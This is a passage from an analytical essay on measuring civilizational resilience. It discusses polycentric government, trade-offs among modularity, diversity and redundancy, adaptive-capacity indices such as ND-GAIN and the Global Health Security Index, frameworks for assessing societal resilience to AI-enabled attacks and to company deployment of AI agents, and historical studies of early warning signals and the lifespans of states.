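Political scientists have studied a similar choice between one large authority and many small ones. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for metropolitan areas with many formally independent centres of decision-making. Reformers at the time tended to regard such areas as wasteful and wanted to merge their governments.

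Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues examined whether merging police departments would improve service by comparing small independent departments around Indianapolis with the large city force in similar neighbourhoods. The small departments generally served residents as well or better. Later studies in other cities found similar results for patrols, but crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale. The best size therefore depends on the task, and a polycentric system can use several sizes at once.

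Polycentric government is supposed to preserve options in two ways. A bad policy does less harm if only one authority adopts it, and the others can copy the policies that work. The evidence for copying comes mainly from the United States. Craig Volden reported in 2006 that states were more likely to adopt features of children's health insurance programmes from states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Charles Shipan and Volden studied anti-smoking laws in 675 American cities from 1975 to 2000. They found signs that cities learned from one another, but also that they competed for business and that smaller cities imitated larger ones. Larger cities were better at learning from others.

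Learning is hard to distinguish from coincidence, because two states with the same problem may adopt the same law independently. Volden's result is better evidence of learning than most because it depends on whether a policy had succeeded. But in a 2017 survey experiment by Daniel Butler, Volden and colleagues, American local officials were less interested in a policy if it came from a government with an opposing ideology. Learning between countries is probably harder, because American states and cities share a language, a legal tradition and a lot of published data.

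Copying also reduces the variety it depends on. If forty states adopt the best health programme, their residents benefit, but the country has fewer alternatives in use when conditions change.

#### Harms that cross every boundary

Separate governments can't contain a harm that reaches all of them, and separation can make that harm worse. Suppose that ten equal regions can each run a factory that earns 30 million a year and causes 100 million of damage in air pollution, spread evenly over all ten. A single government would close the factories. A region deciding alone gains 20 million by running its factory, because it keeps the 30 million and bears only 10 million of the damage. If all ten regions run their factories, each earns 30 million, suffers 100 million of damage, and ends up 70 million worse off.

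Elinor Ostrom replied to this objection in 2010, writing about climate change. She argued that many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, and that towns and regions can build trust and gain experience while negotiations for a global treaty drag on. In the example, if the factory also caused 25 million in harm from illness in its own region, that region's total harm would be 35 million, and it would close the factory without a treaty.

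Her reply works when the local benefits are large enough. She accepted that local efforts alone would not solve the problem. A polycentric system can add a larger authority for the harms that need one, rather like the nested levels of a panarchy. But everyone then depends on that authority, and its mistakes can affect every region.

### Where the three features conflict

A community of 62 bottlenose dolphins in Doubtful Sound, New Zealand, illustrates how much can depend on a few links between modules. Newman and Girvan report that it split into two groups for about two years, apparently after some dolphins on the boundary disappeared, and that the groups rejoined when some of those dolphins returned. *Exotic Plant Infestation Is Associated with Decreased Modularity*, a study of prairie plants and their pollinators, describes a general dilemma in which isolated modules are vulnerable because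 species from elsewhere can't rescue them, while weak boundaries let disturbances spread. The study suggests that there may be a best level of modularity, perhaps varying with how harsh the environment is, but it could not test this with a single year of data.

The same dilemma arises for two regions that trade grain. Each needs 100 tonnes a year and usually harvests 140. In one year, a drought halves the harvest in one region. In another, a blight halves that region's harvest and, if the border is open, spreads with the grain and halves the other region's harvest too.

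| Disturbance | Shortage with an open border | Shortage with a closed border |
|---|---|---|
| Drought in one region | 0 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Blight that spreads through trade | 60 tonnes | 30 tonnes |

During the drought, a closed border leaves one region hungry while the other has 40 tonnes to spare, so modularity makes the redundancy useless. But the closed border halves the total shortage during the blight.

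Diversity conflicts with redundancy because unlike parts are harder to substitute for one another. Suppose ten towns each have one water pump, and each pump has a 10 percent chance of being out of order at any given time. If all the pumps are the same model, two shared spares are enough 93 percent of the time. If there are five models with two pumps each, the towns need five spares, one of each model, to have enough 95 percent of the time. But with five models, a design flaw in one would stop two pumps instead of ten.

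Two reviews from 2012 take these conflicts into account. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions for general resilience, including modularity and openness (the ease with which people, goods and ideas move in and out of a system), which cannot both be maximized. Reinette Biggs and colleagues propose seven principles for keeping the benefits of ecosystems resilient. They recommend maintaining diversity and redundancy but only managing connectivity, since it can help recovery or spread a disturbance. They also caution that too much diversity and redundancy can make a system inefficient and slow to respond.

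An index that adds scores for diversity, redundancy and modularity ignores the type of disturbance. If the two grain regions close their border, their modularity score might rise from 2 to 9 out of 10 while the other two scores stay the same. The total rises by 7 whether the next disturbance is a drought or a blight, though the closed border helps only in a blight. Changing the weights, a common remedy in composite indices, would not solve the problem, because with any fixed positive weight closing the border raises the total even when a drought is coming, and with any negative weight it lowers the total even when a blight is coming.

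The regions would do best with a normally open border that they can close quickly. With perfect timing, they would have no shortage in the drought and a shortage of 30 tonnes in the blight, the better result in each row of the table. But their modularity score in an ordinary year would be low, because Q is calculated from existing links, regardless of whether anyone can cut them. The arrangement also depends on inspectors who can recognize the blight before the first infected shipment crosses.

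## Adaptive capacity and the indices that try to measure it

Adaptive capacity is the ability of people and institutions to adjust to change, whether or not they have used it yet. A region's adaptive capacity includes, for example, inspectors who can recognize a new blight and officials who will act on their warning.

Most attempts to measure adaptive capacity come from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines it in the glossary in *Annex II* (2022) as the ability to adjust to potential damage, take advantage of opportunities or respond to consequences. This definition is broad, and researchers have interpreted it very differently. *Adaptive capacity to climate change* (Siders, 2019) reviewed 276 studies and found more than 64 indices or frameworks for assessing adaptive capacity, and 158 factors that supposedly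 determine it. Forty-six percent of the studies cited no earlier work on adaptive capacity, so two indices with the same name may have very little in common.

Researchers often distinguish three capacities. When a river floods a town, coping capacity gets people through the week, with boats, shelters and sandbags. Adaptive capacity, in the narrower sense, lets them raise the houses and change the building code before the next flood. Transformative capacity, or transformability, would let them move uphill and stop depending on riverside farms. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* that coping is in tension with the other two, because it preserves the present arrangement while adapting and transforming may mean giving it up. In the flooded town, for example, coping well may mean that people never move uphill.

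### A capacity that shows only in use

A town's savings, roads and schools are visible, but whether its people would use them to prepare for a flood becomes clear only when a flood comes or threatens. Even then the evidence is ambiguous, because a town that does badly may have lacked the means or not used them, and one that does well may just have had a small flood.

Early research avoided this difficulty by counting assets. *Adaptive Capacity* (Mortreux and Barnett) traces this approach to studies of poor households, which listed five kinds of capital: natural, physical, financial, social and human. Researchers assumed that people with more capital could adapt better. As late as 2015, *What Actually Confers Adaptive Capacity?* (Bryan, Huai and colleagues) called that assumption largely untested.

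Several of the cases that Mortreux and Barnett collected contradict it. In northern Burkina Faso, the Fulbe traditionally had more wealth and higher standing than the Rimaaibe, but the Rimaaibe were adapting better. The Rimaaibe earned their living in several ways, while the Fulbe had fewer options because they valued living apart in the bush. In fishing communities in South India, the most vulnerable households were wealthier ones that lived from fishing alone, not the poorest. A review of more than 300 examples of adaptation in the United Kingdom found that over half were research activities, which at best showed an intention to adapt.

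Beliefs may predict behaviour better than assets do. In a study of rice farmers in Sri Lanka, the best predictor of whether someone intended to adapt was the belief that adapting would work. But the study measured intentions, and Mortreux and Barnett complain that the whole field has too little evidence of what people actually did.

Suppose one district has 90 percent of the resources it needs for a drought and a 30 percent chance of using them in time, while another has 50 percent of what it needs and an 80 percent chance of using it in time. On average, the first district will use 27 percent of the resources it needs and the second 40 percent, but an index that measures only resources would wrongly rank the first district higher.

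### How to build an index

An index maker chooses indicators, such as doctors per 1,000 people, literacy and national income, then rescales them, usually from 0 to 1, so that indicators in different units can be combined. If the countries in the index range from 0.1 to 5 doctors per 1,000 people, a country with 2.55 is halfway and scores 0.5. If a new country then joins with 10 doctors per 1,000 people, that score drops to about 0.25, even though the country still has as many doctors as before. The linear scale also treats a country's first doctor per 1,000 people as worth no more than its fifth.

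The index maker then chooses weights and a rule for combining the scores, and the choice between common rules can change a ranking even when the scores stay the same. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for money, 0.9 for skills and 0.1 for government, while a second scores 0.6 for each. With equal weights, the first country has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.63 against 0.60. But it has the lower geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together), 0.43 against 0.60. It also ranks lower if the index uses each country's lowest score, 0.1 against 0.6.

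The choice depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Gary Yohe and Richard Tol conjectured in 2001 that they mostly can't, and that a system's adaptive capacity is limited by the weakest of eight determinants:

- the available technology
- resources and how they are distributed
- institutions and who makes the decisions
- human capital, such as education
- social capital, including property rights
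- ways of spreading risk, such as insurance
- decision-makers' ability to manage information and be believed
- the public's understanding of where the danger comes from

Under the weakest-link hypothesis, a country with plenty of money and engineers would still fail to evacuate a coast if nobody believed its government, and more engineers wouldn't help.

Tol and Yohe (2006), in *The Weakest Link Hypothesis for Adaptive Capacity*, tested the idea with a formula that includes all three rules as special cases. If A is the score for each determinant and *w* its weight, the total is

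Score = (Σ w A^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

The number γ sets how hard it is for one determinant to replace another.

| γ | Can strengths make up for weaknesses? | Uneven country | Even country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, at a constant rate | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | Yes, with growing difficulty | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 1 (as a limit) | Partly, but one score of zero makes the total zero | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Only a little | 0.25 | 0.60 |
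| Infinite (as a limit) | No | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The ranking reverses when γ is only about 0.2, so the uneven country's first place under the arithmetic mean holds only if its strengths can make up for its weakness almost perfectly.

Tol and Yohe then estimated γ from national data on six outcomes. For the share of people affected by natural disasters, infant mortality and the treatment of drinking water, they found qualified support for a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which the weakest determinant matters a lot but others can compensate for it, though with increasing difficulty. For life expectancy, sanitation and nutrition, the determinants could substitute for one another almost freely. The determinants that mattered also differed between risks.

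Most of these outcomes describe how well a country looks after its people in ordinary times, not how well it adjusts to change. Some indices include infant mortality among their indicators of adaptive capacity. The disaster figures, averaged over 1991 to 2000, come closest to a real test, and they support the modified form of the weakest-link hypothesis. Nobody can estimate γ for something as broad as civilizational optionality, so reporting both the lowest score and the average would be safer than relying on either alone.

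A Stanford thesis also called *Adaptive capacity to climate change* offers a way to reconcile the two views. It sorts the 158 determinants into eight functions and argues that a society needs all eight but can achieve each in several ways. A town could warn people of a flood with sirens, telephones or neighbours knocking on doors. If the sirens score 0.2 and the telephones 0.8, an index maker could score the warning function 0.8, then compare that with the other functions' scores to find the weakest.

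### ND-GAIN

One of the best-known national indices is the Notre Dame Global Adaptation Initiative's Country Index, or ND-GAIN, which ranks more than 180 countries. In its 2015 methodology, the vulnerability score covers food, water, health, ecosystems, housing and infrastructure. Each of these six sectors has two indicators of exposure to climate change, two of sensitivity to it and two of adaptive capacity. The indicators of adaptive capacity include medical staff, sanitation, dams, paved roads and access to electricity. A separate score for readiness, the ability to put investment in adaptation to use, has economic, governance and social parts. The final score is

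ND-GAIN = (readiness − vulnerability + 1) × 50

A country with a readiness of 0.6 and a vulnerability of 0.4 scores 60. A country with a readiness of 0.4 and a vulnerability of 0.2 gets the same score, although the first country has both more means to invest and more need to.

ND-GAIN combines its indicators with arithmetic means, which sets γ to 0, so paved roads can offset poor sanitation in a country's score. Scores also rise strongly with national income, and ND-GAIN's makers publish a second version that adjusts for income. An index of 45 indicators is useful for prediction only if it predicts better than income alone, which is easy to look up.

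Mortreux and Barnett criticize equally weighted national indices more broadly, arguing that the theory behind them applies best to households, explains less as the unit gets larger, and has very little relevance to countries. National averages also hide the differences between places that determine who adapts. Because a civilization is larger than a country, its average would hide even more of these differences.

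### Tests against disasters

In 2017, Laura Bakkensen and colleagues tested five American indices, three of resilience and two of vulnerability, against disaster records from the southeastern United States. Four explained property damage in the expected direction, but only three explained deaths. The result is encouraging for floods and hurricanes, which strike the region often enough to provide data. However, an index that predicts damage may not predict deaths, and neither outcome shows whether a county changed anything after a disaster.

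Jochen Hinkel argued in *Indicators of vulnerability and adaptive capacity* (2011) that people expected too much of such indices. He listed six purposes people had for them, including allocating money for adaptation, monitoring policy and raising awareness. He concluded that indicators suited only one, identifying vulnerable people and places, and only at a local scale, where researchers can define the system narrowly and learn from past harm. He thought even speaking of "measuring" vulnerability raised false expectations. An index covering a whole civilization and unknown dangers meets neither condition.

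#### The pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was the most prominent test of a national index, though an unplanned one. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 began to spread within months, and both countries soon had some of the highest reported death tolls in the world.

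Early studies found that the index was a poor predictor. In 2020, Enoch Abbey and colleagues reported that it had not predicted how well the wealthy countries of the OECD responded. Some global comparisons found more reported deaths in countries with higher scores.

But countries with high scores tend to have older populations and better records. Suppose that COVID-19 kills 5 percent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 percent of everyone else, and that the same share of people catch it in two countries. If 20 percent of people are over 65 in the first country and 4 percent in the second, about 1.08 percent of those infected die in the first and about 0.30 percent in the second. The first country has 3.6 times the death rate even though both responded equally well. If the second country also records only a third of its deaths, the first country's reported death rate is almost 11 times as high.

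Later studies tried to correct for this. Sofija Markovic and colleagues (2022) concluded that the link between high scores and high mortality came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and adjusted them for age. By that measure, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, though the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Jessica Bell and Jennifer Nuzzo, two of the index's leaders, took part in this study.

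The corrections have not settled the question. A large 2022 study in *The Lancet* also adjusted for age and under-reporting, and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. This conflicts with the result for excess deaths, although the two studies measured different outcomes. Together they suggest that the index carries some information about who survived, but not enough to rank countries reliably. The *Lancet* study also found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and one another, which fits the research on households, where people's beliefs could matter more than their possessions.

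### An index for the risks of advanced AI

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues published in September 2025, applies the same approach to AI. AI companies test what their models can do, but the harm a model causes also depends on the society where it is used. A model that helps people write malicious software is more dangerous in a country where people rarely update their computers.

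The framework has three categories. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely or worse. Coping capacity covers the means to respond immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce or prepare for the risk over the longer term, including transformative measures such as AI-enabled cyber defence. The prototype covers cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The data can come from questionnaires, experts or published statistics. Gandhi and colleagues tried the prototype on Australia using public data, and these are some of the entries.

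| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 97.1% of people use the internet | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
| Coping capacity | 1.8 million developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, 19th in the world | 61.1% for medical supplies in the Global Health Security Index, 15th in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | No requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA |

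Some of these proxies are rough. The number of developers on GitHub is used as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but most developers don't work in cybersecurity. One entry on readiness for chemical and biological attacks is a B− that Claude, an AI model, assigned against a NATO standard. The entries for adaptive capacity also conflict. Australia is in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, yet 85 percent of its government bodies fell short of the required practices. Averaging the entries would have hidden this contradiction, which is probably the most useful thing in the table for an Australian minister.

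Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score. They had no comparable data for other countries and had not defined adequate resilience, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were good enough. They did identify possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and screening of DNA orders.

Nobody has validated the framework. Much of its biological half comes from the Global Health Security Index, so that half inherits the index's mixed record. Researchers could start testing the framework on ordinary events rather than wait for an AI-enabled attack. One such event is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which cost Australia over a billion Australian dollars by one estimate the framework cites. If the cyber indicators are valid, countries that scored well before the outage should have recovered sooner than countries with similar exposure and lower scores.

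The prototype also omits loss of control over advanced AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but judged the definitions too undeveloped. The framework therefore covers sudden attacks but not the lasting commitments MacAskill fears most.

#### From countries to companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (August 2026) adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They ask how a company's decisions affect everyone else's ability to withstand failures. A company that persuades thousands of hospitals to rely on its agents increases society's vulnerability, but it also increases the hospitals' coping capacity if it gives them a way to stop a faulty agent quickly.

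The company version has 16 indicators:

- four for vulnerability, such as how widely the company deploys its agents and how much they may do without approval
- four for coping capacity, such as ways to halt an agent and to repair the harm it caused
- six for adaptive capacity, such as outside testing and public reports of incidents
- two for transformative capacity, one for AI tools that strengthen others' defences and one for tools that let customers govern their own agents

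Simons and colleagues applied it to 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helps sell products, as with security software and ways to verify an agent's identity. It was weaker where a commitment could cost the company money, such as fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, duties to shut agents down, or compensation for people the agents harm.

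The counts alone would have given a different impression, because a company can write about a subject at length without promising anything. Risk thresholds had the most passages of any indicator, with 25, and error remediation was also among the top four, with 15. Yet when Simons and colleagues read the passages, they found that firm limits and remedies for harmed people were among the weak points.

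The trial measured Microsoft's disclosures rather than its conduct, and Simons and colleagues don't present it as a verified assessment. They leave validation to future work, and suggest checking whether independent readers would classify the passages the same way and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. The second check matters more, because readers could agree on how to classify documents that have no bearing on what happens when an agent fails.

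### When governments want a better score

An index of adaptive capacity is easy to calculate from national statistics, so it passes the first test for a proxy. The second test is prediction, where these indices have a mixed record for familiar disasters and no record for advanced AI. Even an index that predicts well may stop doing so once governments benefit from their scores.

The economic part of ND-GAIN's readiness score came from *Doing Business*, a World Bank ranking of how easy countries made it to run a company. Governments competed to improve their rank. In 2021, the bank ended the ranking after investigators found that staff had altered data for several countries. Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank, and the changes to its data moved China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition.

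A government can also make real improvements that raise its score without making the country much safer. Suppose the uneven country, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, can raise any one of them by 0.1. Improving skills, one of its strong scores, costs 1 million, and improving government, its weak score, costs 10 million. Under the arithmetic mean, either change adds 0.033 to the total, so a government that wants a better rank will choose the less expensive one, skills. Under the geometric mean, improving the weak score adds about seven times as much but costs ten times as much, so skills still give a larger gain per million spent. Only an index that takes the lowest score would lead the government to fix its main weakness, because improving skills would add nothing.

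Indices that rely on public documents are even easier to score well on. The Global Health Security Index uses openly available information, so a country can gain points by publishing a plan, whether or not anyone has practised it. A high score can make leaders complacent. In February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the index at a press conference as evidence that the United States was the best prepared country for an epidemic. Such complacency resembles the overcompensation Sagan feared at nuclear sites.

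Keeping the score out of budget decisions and rankings would reduce these problems, but it would also give governments much less reason to pay attention to it.

### Adjusting to a change and refusing it

The third test is whether a proxy tracks the futures still available or only the survival of the present order. Adaptive capacity does better here than speed of recovery, because people who adapt may end up with different houses, jobs and laws. But the IPCC's definition leaves out the ability to stop a change. It covers only adjusting to a change that is already happening or on its way, profiting from it, or responding to its consequences.

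This causes little confusion in climate research, which has a separate word, mitigation, for cutting the emissions that cause warming. Climate researchers therefore know that adaptive capacity covers only part of a society's response. Someone who applies the index to another subject can easily overlook the other part, which is reducing the cause of the problem.

Suppose two countries consider handing their welfare offices over to an AI system. The first retrains its staff, rewrites its forms and closes the old offices within six months. The second needs a vote in parliament and takes three years, and its law keeps the old offices open for five years after that. An index based on skills, internet access and efficient administration would rank the first country well ahead. The first is better at adjusting, but the second has kept more options, because it can go back to its old offices if the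 system turns out to deny benefits unfairly. The first would have to hire and train people for jobs that no longer exist.

Simons and colleagues acknowledge the related objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. Their framework partly addresses this by including limits on how customers may use agents and ways to halt them. The country framework likewise includes screening DNA orders, which can prevent an attack. But these measures control the use of a technology people have already accepted. Neither set of indicators covers whether a society could decline the technology or give it up later.

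Some of that ability is measurable. An auditor could record how many of a government's essential contracts allow it to leave, how long it would take to restore the previous system, whether anyone still knows how to run it, and whether major laws have the expiry dates that MacAskill recommends. The IPCC calls a limit to adaptation soft when options may exist but are not currently available, and hard when no action can avoid an intolerable risk. A commitment that nobody can undo turns a soft limit into a hard one, and skill at adjusting cannot reverse that change.

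More power to refuse can also reduce a country's options. If every affected industry can veto a new technology, the country keeps its present arrangements and loses the alternatives. As with reserves, the effect also depends on who holds the power.

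## Whether societies behave like ecosystems or evolving lineages

The case for diversity, redundancy and modularity comes mostly from studies of forests, bacteria and computer models. Applying it to a civilization means assuming that these features have the same effects in economies and governments. Historians and archaeologists can partly test this assumption by checking whether past societies lost and regained resilience as ecosystems do.

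### Slow recovery as a warning sign

Systems near a threshold tend to recover more slowly from small disturbances, which ecologists call critical slowing down. In the fishery equation, heavier fishing raises the share of a small deviation that remains after one unit of time from 14 to 42 percent. Slow recovery leaves two traces in a yearly record. Successive years become more alike, because last year's disturbance hasn't faded, and fluctuations grow, because new disturbances add to old ones. If a share *a* of each deviation remains after a year, and each year brings a fresh disturbance with variance σ², then

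Autocorrelation = a

Variance = σ² / (1 − a²)

Autocorrelation, *a*, is the correlation between one year's value and the next. If *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance increases about fourfold, from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ².

According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a real system's threshold is often hard to determine in advance, but variance and autocorrelation rise in many kinds of systems as they approach one. A historian could look for these signs using only a long record of one activity.

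#### Felled trees in the American Southwest

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used an unusually good record of building activity. Archaeologists have spent a century recovering timbers from Pueblo settlements, and tree rings date the felling of many of them to the exact year. Counts of these timbers by year show how much people built from about AD 500 to 1300. The record covers five transformations, in which building dwindled and, in most cases, people also changed where they lived and how they made buildings and pottery.

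The researchers removed the long-term trend from the counts and calculated autocorrelation within a sliding window, usually 60 years long. Autocorrelation and variance both rose for decades before four of the five transformations. To test whether chance could explain the rise in autocorrelation, the researchers generated 1,000 artificial series for each period with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The combined probability of such strong rises occurring by chance was 0.0038.

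They illustrate the mechanism with a model of public attitudes:

A(this year) = tanh(P + c × A(last year) + noise)

Here A is the average attitude, from −1 if everyone is content to 1 if everyone wants change. P is how serious people think their problems are, and c is the pressure to agree with others. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If c is 1.5 and P is 0, a contented society settles at −0.86, and 39 percent of a small deviation remains after a year. Raising P to 0.2 moves the average only to −0.65, but 87 percent of a small deviation remains after a year. At 0.25 the contented state no longer exists, and the average rises to 0.93.

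Climate is the obvious rival explanation, because these societies lived mainly on maize. Building correlated with maize-growing conditions over the preceding six years. But every period had bad years that were not followed by a collapse, and in the 1100s building declined before the great drought. *Ecosystem impacts by the Ancestral Puebloans of Chaco Canyon, New Mexico, USA* describes a combined explanation for Chaco Canyon, a major Pueblo centre, in which tree removal and erosion had already weakened the land when the drought came. Plunkett and Swindles (2022), in *Bucking the trend*, warn against linking climate to social change merely because the two coincide. The remote Irish upland they studied had a long history of occupation through the climate swings of the last millennium.

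The growing number of dated trees could also explain part of the rise in autocorrelation. Suppose that real building activity varies by 20 percent around its average, with an autocorrelation of 0.5, and that chance determines which timbers survive. With 10 dated trees a year, random noise lowers the measured autocorrelation to about 0.14. With 100 trees a year it is 0.40, even though the society recovers just as quickly. Building was increasing in the phases that Scheffer and colleagues examined, and their artificial series would not reproduce this effect.

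They also examined only periods that ended in a transformation. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings used simulations to show how this can mislead. Systems that collapsed purely by chance often seemed to slow down beforehand, because a run of random shocks in the same direction resembles slow recovery.

In the late 1200s, the whole remaining farming population left the Four Corners region. Scheffer and colleagues found no clear warning before this departure, the most dramatic of the five transformations, and attributed it to climate and outside social pressures. Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016), in *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, had earlier examined part of the same event using the sizes of more than 2,500 dwellings and other structures. At Mesa Verde, the sizes of settlements and public buildings became more varied before everyone left. Whether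 researchers find a warning therefore depends on what they measure.

Spielmann and colleagues compared Mesa Verde with Zuni, where people also faced drought but stayed in the region. Between about 1260 and 1300, the whole Zuni population moved from small scattered dwellings into planned towns of 200 to 1,500 rooms. Settlement sizes had become more varied there too, but public buildings had not, and the researchers think stable institutions helped people manage the change. This is plausible, but farmland per person fell at Mesa Verde and held steady at Zuni, so two cases can't separate the effect of institutions from that of farmland.

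#### False and missing alarms

Modern tests with much better data have had mixed results. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that the signal had no practical use for predicting honey bee colony collapse. It cites earlier work in which such signals had limited use in real lakes and falsely predicted an abrupt loss of sea ice. For epidemics, *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) identifies unreliable diagnosis as another obstacle.

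A signal can also be missing when a threshold is close. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows mathematically that stable parts of a system can mask the slowing until very late if researchers measure the wrong variable. For example, a country's trade could look steady while trust in its courts was close to collapse.

False alarms matter more when collapses are rare. Suppose one decade in 20 ends in collapse, and a warning signal appears before 80 percent of collapses and in 20 percent of other decades. Only about 17 percent of alarms would then be correct.

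Even a correct warning signal doesn't show whether the coming change is good or bad. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) looked for slowing in students' practice scores. About 78 percent of the students with early signals went on to a major change in their scores, which means that many apparent false alarms preceded real changes other than dropping out. A country about to escape a dictatorship might show the same signals as one about to fall into civil war.

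### Do states age?

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used survival analysis to estimate the risk that a state would end at each age, given that it had lasted that long. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the data covered 324 premodern states. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, whereas people's risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. The researchers suggest that environmental damage, inequality, growing complexity and exploitative institutions might wear states down. A second database of 291 polities gave similar results, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024).

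In an earlier study of 42 empires, Samuel Arbesman found no ageing. An empire that had lasted 200 years was as likely to end as one that had lasted 20. The larger sample deserves more weight, and a mixture of strong and weak states can't by itself explain the rising risk found there, because the average risk falls as the weak states disappear. If half of all states had a constant 2 percent yearly risk and half had 0.5 percent, the average would start at 1.25 percent and fall to about 0.8 percent after a century. Such a mixture could explain why the risk levels off, because the states that reach 200 may have been unusually strong from the start.

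The low risk in youth is more doubtful. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, built the main database and describes it in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024). It includes only states whose institutions could function without relying on the ruler's charisma. This rule probably excludes many states that fell apart when their founder died, which would make young states look safer than they were. Short-lived states are also less likely to have left records.

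The database also counts very different events as endings, including Rome's change from republic to empire and a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, a Bangladesh Post article by members of the team, reports that the trend remained when they left out dynasties. But the database would still record a reform that opened new possibilities the same way as a collapse that closed them. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts the database, warns users not to confuse its entries with societies or civilizations.

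Other mechanisms could produce a lifespan of about two centuries. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates states that go into crisis when their elites outnumber the available positions. The first simulated states in a region take around 500 years to reach that point, while later ones take about 200 because they start with larger populations. The pattern also isn't universal. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities, found that in some countries the risk was high at first, then fell, and later rose again.

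### Do repeated shocks make societies stronger?

The ageing study suggests that states weaken as they age. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found a more hopeful pattern, in which populations that were disturbed often became more resilient. They combined radiocarbon dates from 16 regions over 30,000 years, using the number of dated remains as a rough index of population. They identified 154 downturns, periods when the index fell significantly below the expected growth, with a median length of 98 years.

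For each downturn, let *b* be the index at the start, *x* its lowest value and *e* its value at the end. They calculated

Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

If the index falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90, resistance is 0.43 and resilience is 0.6. This measure of resilience is closer to engineering resilience than to resilience in Holling's sense.

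Regions with more frequent downturns had shallower ones and recovered better. The frequency of downturns accounted for 46 percent of the variation in resistance and 29 percent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than most other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that survivors learned about their land, strengthened their networks and passed on useful practices.

Part of this result may come from how the study calculated frequency, which was to divide each downturn's place in its region's sequence by the downturn's length. The fifth downturn in a region scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. A short downturn also has less time to become deep, so some link between frequency and resistance would appear even if nobody had learned anything. The study also left out regions without downturns, which might have shown whether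 people can be resilient without repeated practice.

Similarly, *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* found that forests regrew faster where past disturbances had been more frequent. But it also cites studies in which recovery slowed as disturbance increased, and it distinguishes natural disturbances from the newer kinds that people cause. Past disturbance may aid recovery from familiar, moderate shocks, but neither study shows that it aids recovery from new kinds.

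The three historical studies make it plausible that societies can lose resilience gradually and learn from setbacks. None of them measured diversity, redundancy or modularity directly, so they provide little evidence that these features have the same effects in societies as in ecosystems.

### One civilization has no competitors

Natural selection needs a population of variants, and there is only one global civilization. Suppose 1,000 separate civilizations each had a 1 percent chance per century of destroying themselves. About ten would disappear in the first century, and if some designs were safer than others, those designs would make up a growing share of the survivors. A single civilization with the same risk has about a 40 percent chance of destroying itself within 5,000 years, and there would be no safer civilization to replace it. Its survival so far is weak evidence that its structure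 is sound, because people can look back only from a civilization that has survived.

Selection happens inside a civilization. Firms compete, states conquer one another, and people abandon ideas that don't work. When firms go bankrupt, people can learn from their failures while the economy as a whole survives. People can also copy a successful policy without waiting for the countries that lack it to collapse, which makes cultural change faster and less harmful than natural selection.

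This reply justifies keeping variety within a civilization, but competition between its parts may favour traits that harm the whole. In the simulation of Old World states, about 30 percent of states fell to internal crises and rivals annexed the rest. This selection favours states that are good at conquest, and every conquest leaves fewer independent states. Competition between firms similarly removes spare capacity that would help everyone in a crisis.

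Internal variety also can't correct an error that destroys all the parts at once. In the past, people often survived the fall of their state. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* describes many collapses as slow and mild, and some as good for the state's subjects. It argues that the outcome depends partly on how easily and safely people can return to other ways of living, and that a modern collapse would probably be much worse. A farmer could keep farming after an empire dissolved, but few people in a modern city could feed themselves if trade stopped.

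### People can see some disasters coming

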